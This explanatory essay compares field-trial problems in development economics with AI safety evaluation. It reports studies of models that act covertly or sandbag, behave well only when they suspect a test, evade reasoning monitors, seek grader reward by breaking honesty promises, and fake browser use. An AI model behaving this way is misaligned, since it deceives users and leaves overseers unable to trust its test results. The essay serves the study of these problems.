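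Developers could train a test model to be power-seeking, see which harmless traits rose with it, and avoid training those traits in other models. This method depends on spillover working similarly in both directions. The reverse effect was a fair guide for reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56, but nearly useless for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when its purpose seems harmless.

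### What a correlation of 0.71 is worth

If the predicted and actual values follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.71 means the predictions correctly identify the larger of two randomly chosen side effects about 76 percent of the time. The figure is 70 percent for a correlation of 0.58 and 62 percent for Claude's 0.35, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

Suppose a developer can investigate only the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest. On the same assumption, a correlation of 0.71 means that she will find about half of the 10% that are actually largest, five times as many as she would find by choosing at random. The predictions are therefore a sensible way to decide which tests to run first, but if she skipped the other tests, she would miss the other half of the largest effects.

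The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the side effects. If every side effect were three times as large in a new model as in the old ones, the order would be the same and the correlation would be 1, but a developer who used the old models to predict the sizes would underestimate each one by a factor of three.

There is some reason to expect this with a more capable model. In Betley's experiments, the stronger models misbehaved more. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, each twice, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Across the 12 models, the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). Nemotron, the largest model in Hunter's study, is smaller than both of those two.

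A forecaster already has reason to expect larger side effects in a new, more capable model than in Hunter's three models, so the new model is not exchangeable with them in that respect. She could try to adjust for capability, but three models are too few to estimate its effect, and two of them are versions of the same model. Small models are not necessarily safe either. Haseeb and Tahir's model had only 3 billion parameters, and after training on bad advice it gave misaligned answers to about 30 percent of unrelated questions.

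The length of training also matters. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have avoided it with little loss in coding performance. Betley's team, working with a different model, had doubted that stopping early would work. A developer who trains a new model for longer than Hunter's team did has another reason not to expect the same amounts of misalignment.

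The ranking of the side effects may carry over to other models better than their size. Nemotron has about 13 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B and comes from another company, yet largely the same traits moved most in all three models. That is encouraging, but the evidence only covers models from 9 to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest models today are probably much larger.

The two best predictors that depend on the trait resemble the choice that Pritchett and Sandefur described. Fine-tuning other models is the right experiment, but it isn't done on the model of interest. A system prompt is a cruder experiment on that model itself. Fine-tuning other models predicted better in Hunter's study, whereas evidence from elsewhere did worse in most of Pritchett and Sandefur's comparisons. But that evidence becomes less useful the more a new model differs from the old ones, while the system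 prompt still tests the developer's own model, takes minutes and requires no training. The developer could use both to list suspected side effects, then fine-tune the new model on a few traits to see how large the side effects are before deciding how far to trust the list for the other traits.

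## Subjects that know they are being studied

A developer who repeats safety tests after fine-tuning a model relies on the model behaving in those tests as it will in use. Researchers who run trials of development programmes similarly rely on participants behaving as they would outside the trial, although participants usually know that they are being studied and which treatment they received. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (*Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, 2014) tested how much this knowledge matters by giving some Tanzanian farmers seed without telling them which kind it was.

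### Seed in closed bags

In 2011 the researchers gave cowpea seed to 583 households around Mikese, in central Tanzania, and assigned them to four groups by lottery. In an ordinary open trial, one group received a modern variety and another received the traditional one, and everyone knew which they had. The other two groups received the same varieties in a double-blind trial, where neither the farmers nor the staff who gave them the seed knew which it was. All the farmers were told that the modern variety had done better in earlier trials. The modern seed came dusted with a purple powder that protects it from insects, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed too. In the double-blind trial, 96 percent of the farmers said they did not know which variety they had.

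The average harvests, in kilograms, were:

| | Modern seed | Traditional seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trial | 9.87 | 7.24 | 2.63 |
| Double-blind trial | 9.91 | 9.40 | 0.51 |

The open trial alone would have suggested that modern seed raised harvests by more than a third. In the double-blind trial, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Farmers with modern seed harvested the same amount whether or not they knew what it was. The gap in the open trial arose because farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested much less than those who planted it without knowing. They had planted it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square metres against about 350 in the double-blind trial. Farmers who knew they had modern seed had more often planted it on good soil.

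Bulte and colleagues use a simple model to separate the seed from the farmer's response to it:

harvest = α + T × seed + B × effort + I × seed × effort

Here seed is 1 for the modern variety and 0 for the traditional one. Effort runs from 0, for a farmer who knows she has traditional seed, to 1, for a farmer who knows she has modern seed. T is what the modern seed adds by itself, B is what extra effort adds with either seed, and I is what effort adds beyond B when the seed is modern. A ministry wants to know T + I, the seed's contribution once farmers have adjusted to it. It should leave out B, because farmers could get that gain with traditional seed by working harder.

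The open trial measures T + B + I, or 2.63, which overstates the seed's contribution, T + I, if B is positive. In the double-blind trial everyone chooses the same intermediate effort, e, so the difference between the seeds is T + e × I, or 0.51. This understates the seed's contribution if I is positive, because farmers who are unsure of their seed don't make full use of it. The two groups with traditional seed differed only in what they knew, and the gap between them, 9.40 − 7.24 = 2.16, is e × B. Since e is at most 1, B is at least 2.16, and T + I is at most 2.63 − 2.16 = 0.47. The lower limit of 0.51 is slightly above this upper limit because both are estimates, but both are close to half a kilogram.

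Measuring effort in the open trial would not have revealed this. The researchers recorded labour, soil quality, plot size, and fertiliser and pesticide use, but adjusting for all of them barely reduced the gap between the two groups with traditional seed. The farmers' behaviour differed mostly in ways that a normal farm survey does not capture, such as the timing or quality of their work.

A serious weakness of the trial is that 260 of the 583 households have no harvest figure, mostly because they never planted the seed. In *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, a post on the World Bank blog Development Impact about an early draft of the paper, the economist Berk Özler pointed out that farmers unsure of their seed might be less inclined to plant it. Leaving out those who didn't plant would then hide part of the effect of not knowing. When he counted failures to harvest as zero kilograms, the gap between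 the two groups with traditional seed vanished.

The published paper has fuller data. Applying the same method to its group sizes gives about 6.3 kilograms for the modern variety and 4.5 for the traditional one in the open trial, and 6.2 and 5.3 in the double-blind trial. By this estimate, hiding the identity of the seed halved the modern variety's advantage, leaving a gap of 17 percent that could be due to chance.

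Özler also suspected that farmers assumed any purple seed was modern. If so, the farmers in the double-blind trial were nearly as hopeful as those who knew they had modern seed. That would explain why all three groups did equally well, and their equal results would not be evidence against the idea that belief drove the harvest.

Özler thinks the open trial answers the policymaker's question, because no government would hand out seed without saying what it was. That may be right for the first season. But 58 percent of the farmers who received modern seed said their harvest was no better than the year before, and Bulte and colleagues expect these farmers to put less into the crop next time. A gain that depends on high expectations could fade in the same village, or never appear in one where people distrust the ministry's seed.

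### Questions that change the answer

A double-blind trial hides who receives the treatment, but participants still know they are in a trial. Measuring the effect of contact with researchers requires varying the contact itself. In *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) randomly chose whom to survey in five field studies, then checked later behaviour in records that did not rely on self-reports. In the three health studies, people who had been surveyed were more likely to treat their water or take out medical insurance. In the two microcredit studies, being surveyed made no difference to borrowing.

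In one of the insurance studies, in the Philippines, surveyed households were 25 percent more likely to sign up, according to Development Impact's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*. They probably weren't trying to please anyone, because the offer came months later, nobody told them that the study was continuing, and at most six of several hundred questions had concerned insurance. More likely, the interview reminded them of insurance, which they had been neglecting, whereas they may already have been thinking about loans.

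In rural Kenya, researchers evaluating the protection of springs from contamination interviewed some households about diarrhoea every two weeks and others every six months. *Providing Safe Water* (Ahuja, Kremer and Zwane, 2010) reports that the households interviewed every two weeks chlorinated their water more often, which water tests confirmed, and that mothers in those households reported less diarrhoea. The difference was large enough to change the conclusion about whether protecting springs worked.

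Treurniet (2021), in *The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology*, found something similar among 2,572 Kenyan farmers who could buy Aflasafe, a product that keeps aflatoxin out of maize. Although at most nine of the survey's 158 questions touched on aflatoxin, being surveyed raised the share of farmers who bought the product by 9.2 percentage points. The project had also offered half of the farmers' groups a higher price for safe maize. This offer increased the quantity of Aflasafe that unsurveyed farmers bought, but had no detectable effect on surveyed farmers. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a researcher who collected data only from surveyed farmers, as most do, would have concluded that the price offer did not increase purchases.

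Ahuja and colleagues recommend using clinic or school records where possible, so that researchers can measure an outcome without meeting the people concerned.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Developers notice it most easily when the reasoning a model writes before acting mentions a test. A model can presumably also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

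Models' awareness of being tested complicates what would otherwise be one of the more encouraging results in AI safety. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught the models principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

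But the models often reasoned that they were being tested for alignment. Schoen's team found causal evidence that this reasoning made covert actions less likely, and that believing the situation was real made such actions more likely. The team therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested produced part of the improvement.

Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a model acts covertly 2 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 percent when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in half of the tests it is given. The measured rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 percent. Now suppose training only raises the share of tests the model recognises to 95 percent. The measured rate falls to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 percent, although the model still acts covertly 20 percent of the time when it believes the situation is real.

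Test awareness can't easily explain all of Schoen's result. Even if o3 never acted covertly when it suspected a test, the tests it failed to recognise would have had to become about thirty times rarer for awareness alone to cut its rate of covert action from 13 to 0.4 percent. Awareness could easily account for some of the fall, but nobody knows how much.

The problem persists in newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's report of the model's test results. The model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that it also took fewer improper actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. That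 may be a real improvement, but greater awareness of being tested would have the same effect on the score, and the two explanations are harder to tell apart when a model can keep things out of its written reasoning.

### What the grader wants

A model may also behave well because it believes its grader rewards good behaviour. The grader can be the program that scores answers in training, a test, or a monitor that watches the model in deployment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency, called reward-seeking, in the versions of o3 that sided increasingly with their grader as reinforcement learning went on. It measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

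To tell a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

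They broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The design resembles the comparison between the two groups of Tanzanian farmers with traditional seed, because the copies started out identical and differed only in what the researchers had led them to believe.

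Telling the model about the grader in its instructions would have been simpler but less reliable, because a capable model may suspect that the instruction is part of a test. In one example, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. A model that seeks reward can therefore pass a test for reward-seeking by choosing the behavior it expects graders to reward.

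As training went on, the models became more sensitive mainly to graders, rather than to documents of any kind. Højmark and colleagues checked this on 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set the grader against users or developers, the later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents set other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training.

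These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and vigji did not find the effect when trying to reproduce it in another model, Olmo 3. But the result shows that one model can look honest or dishonest depending on what it predicts will score well. Safety tests normally reward honesty, so if the later version of o3 inferred this, a test would probably measure a rate closer to 9 percent than to 87 percent.

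Reading the model's reasoning would catch only some of these cases. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted as the grader wanted in 39 to 42 percent.

More training may not remove the habit either. The usual remedy for a proxy goal is to add training situations that distinguish it from the intended goal, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in those too. Penalising a bad answer may teach the model only what the grader rewards in that kind of test. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from Schoen's experiments, in which safety training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

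### Why reweighting does not help

Suppose a developer's tests find misbehaviour in 1 percent of coding tasks and 3 percent of office tasks, and she expects 80 percent of the work in deployment to be coding and the rest to be office tasks. Weighting the two rates by these shares gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 percent. This would be a good forecast if the mix of tasks were the only difference between the tests and deployment.

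Suppose the model recognises the tests, and misbehaves in 5 percent of coding tasks and 20 percent of office tasks when it believes they are real. Its misbehaviour rate in deployment is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percent. Any weighted average of the test rates, 1 and 3 percent, lies between them, so no choice of weights could have produced 8 percent. Splitting the tasks more finely, by language, industry or difficulty, would not help, because every rate in the average would still come from a test.

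In Cartwright's terms, being tested is itself a support factor for the model's good behaviour. It is present in every trial the developer runs and absent from nearly all the situations she cares about. An economist has the same difficulty with inflation or the weather in the year of a trial, but those conditions change by themselves, so a later trial can sample different ones. The developer can't remove the support factor by running another test, because the model would still be under test.

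A developer could try to estimate how suspecting a test affects a model's behavior by comparing test runs in which its reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This is worth doing, but the two sets of runs differ in other ways, as do pupils who come to extra lessons and pupils who stay away. The scenarios that raise no suspicion may also offer little temptation, so the model would behave well in them for that reason. In some of the runs that don't mention a test, the model will have suspected one without writing it down.

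### Tests made from real conversations

Another remedy is to make the test so similar to ordinary use that the model can't recognise it as a test. OpenAI tried this in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). The researchers took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removed the final answer from each, and had a newer model write a new one. Before releasing the model, they could then count how often it deceived the user or otherwise misbehaved. The models showed far fewer signs of suspecting a test than they did in conventional evaluations.

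This is close to what Ahuja and colleagues recommend for households, because the researchers learn from records of ordinary behaviour without staging anything. It also solves the problem of weights, because a random sample of conversations contains each kind of request in its usual proportion.

The method can find problems that nobody has thought to test for. In GPT-5.1, the researchers found what they called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do sums while giving the impression that it had searched for information. A fault in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser. Someone writing honeypot scenarios about blackmail and sabotage would probably not have thought of this.

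Such a test forecasts the rate after release more accurately when the sample is large and the conversations change little. Suppose the new model deceives the user in 20 of 10,000 old conversations, or 0.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.12 to 0.31 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful. But people bring new kinds of work to a new model. If 5 percent of its conversations are of a kind the old sample lacked, and it deceives users in 4 percent of those, the overall rate will be 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.39 percent, nearly twice the forecast. Like Pritchett's local surveys, a production evaluation provides imperfect evidence from the relevant setting, and its error comes mostly from changes since the data were collected.

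The test also does not show where the new model would have led the user over twenty exchanges, because an older model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation. Whoever checks for bad answers, usually another AI model, will miss deception that is good enough. Agents are even harder to test this way. A tester can discard a chat answer, but an agent sends emails and changes files, and letting it do so for real would be reckless. The tester therefore has to simulate the email system and the replies, and each invented detail gives the model another chance to notice that the situation is simulated.

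### Nothing went wrong in n trials

The failures that worry developers most may be too rare to appear in any sample of conversations. If a model fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

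Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper limit of the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. It says how bad the model could be without the record being surprising:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
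| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But a developer who wants to rule out a rate above one failure in 100 million uses would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) builds on the same result, which statisticians have known since at least 1983, to ask which claims a safety test can support. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour on purpose.) Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model's failure rate is p or that it is half of p, and calculates how far seeing no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, should shift the odds between them. Tests of this size are quite informative about common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones. If p is 1 percent, a person who began undecided should afterwards give the higher rate a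 probability of only about 7 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, she should still give it about 44 percent.

The bound of 3/n also assumes independent trials, but test runs often aren't independent. Suppose a laboratory runs 30 scenarios 100 times each and sees no failure. If each scenario either always provokes the failure or never does, repeating it adds no information, and the limit for new scenarios is about 3/30, or 10 percent. Using 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, would understate that limit by a factor of 100.

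Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence more than repetition does. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects nine tests in ten. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real situations, and the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it suspects every test, the trials set no limit. Kaur makes the related point that when a model infers it is being tested and settles on a single strategy, that strategy caps how much all the results together can reveal.

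Kaur suggests solving this with better tests rather than more tests. Suppose a skilled red-teaming campaign would provoke harm from 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. If it provokes none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. An ordinary set of prompts aimed at failures with a rate of 0.1 percent would need about 4,400 clean answers to achieve the same reduction. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real procedure. They would also have to hold for a model that suspects it is being tested. If suspicion made unsafe models as hard to provoke as safe ones, the campaign would provoke no harm 90 percent of the time with either kind, and that result would not be evidence of safety.
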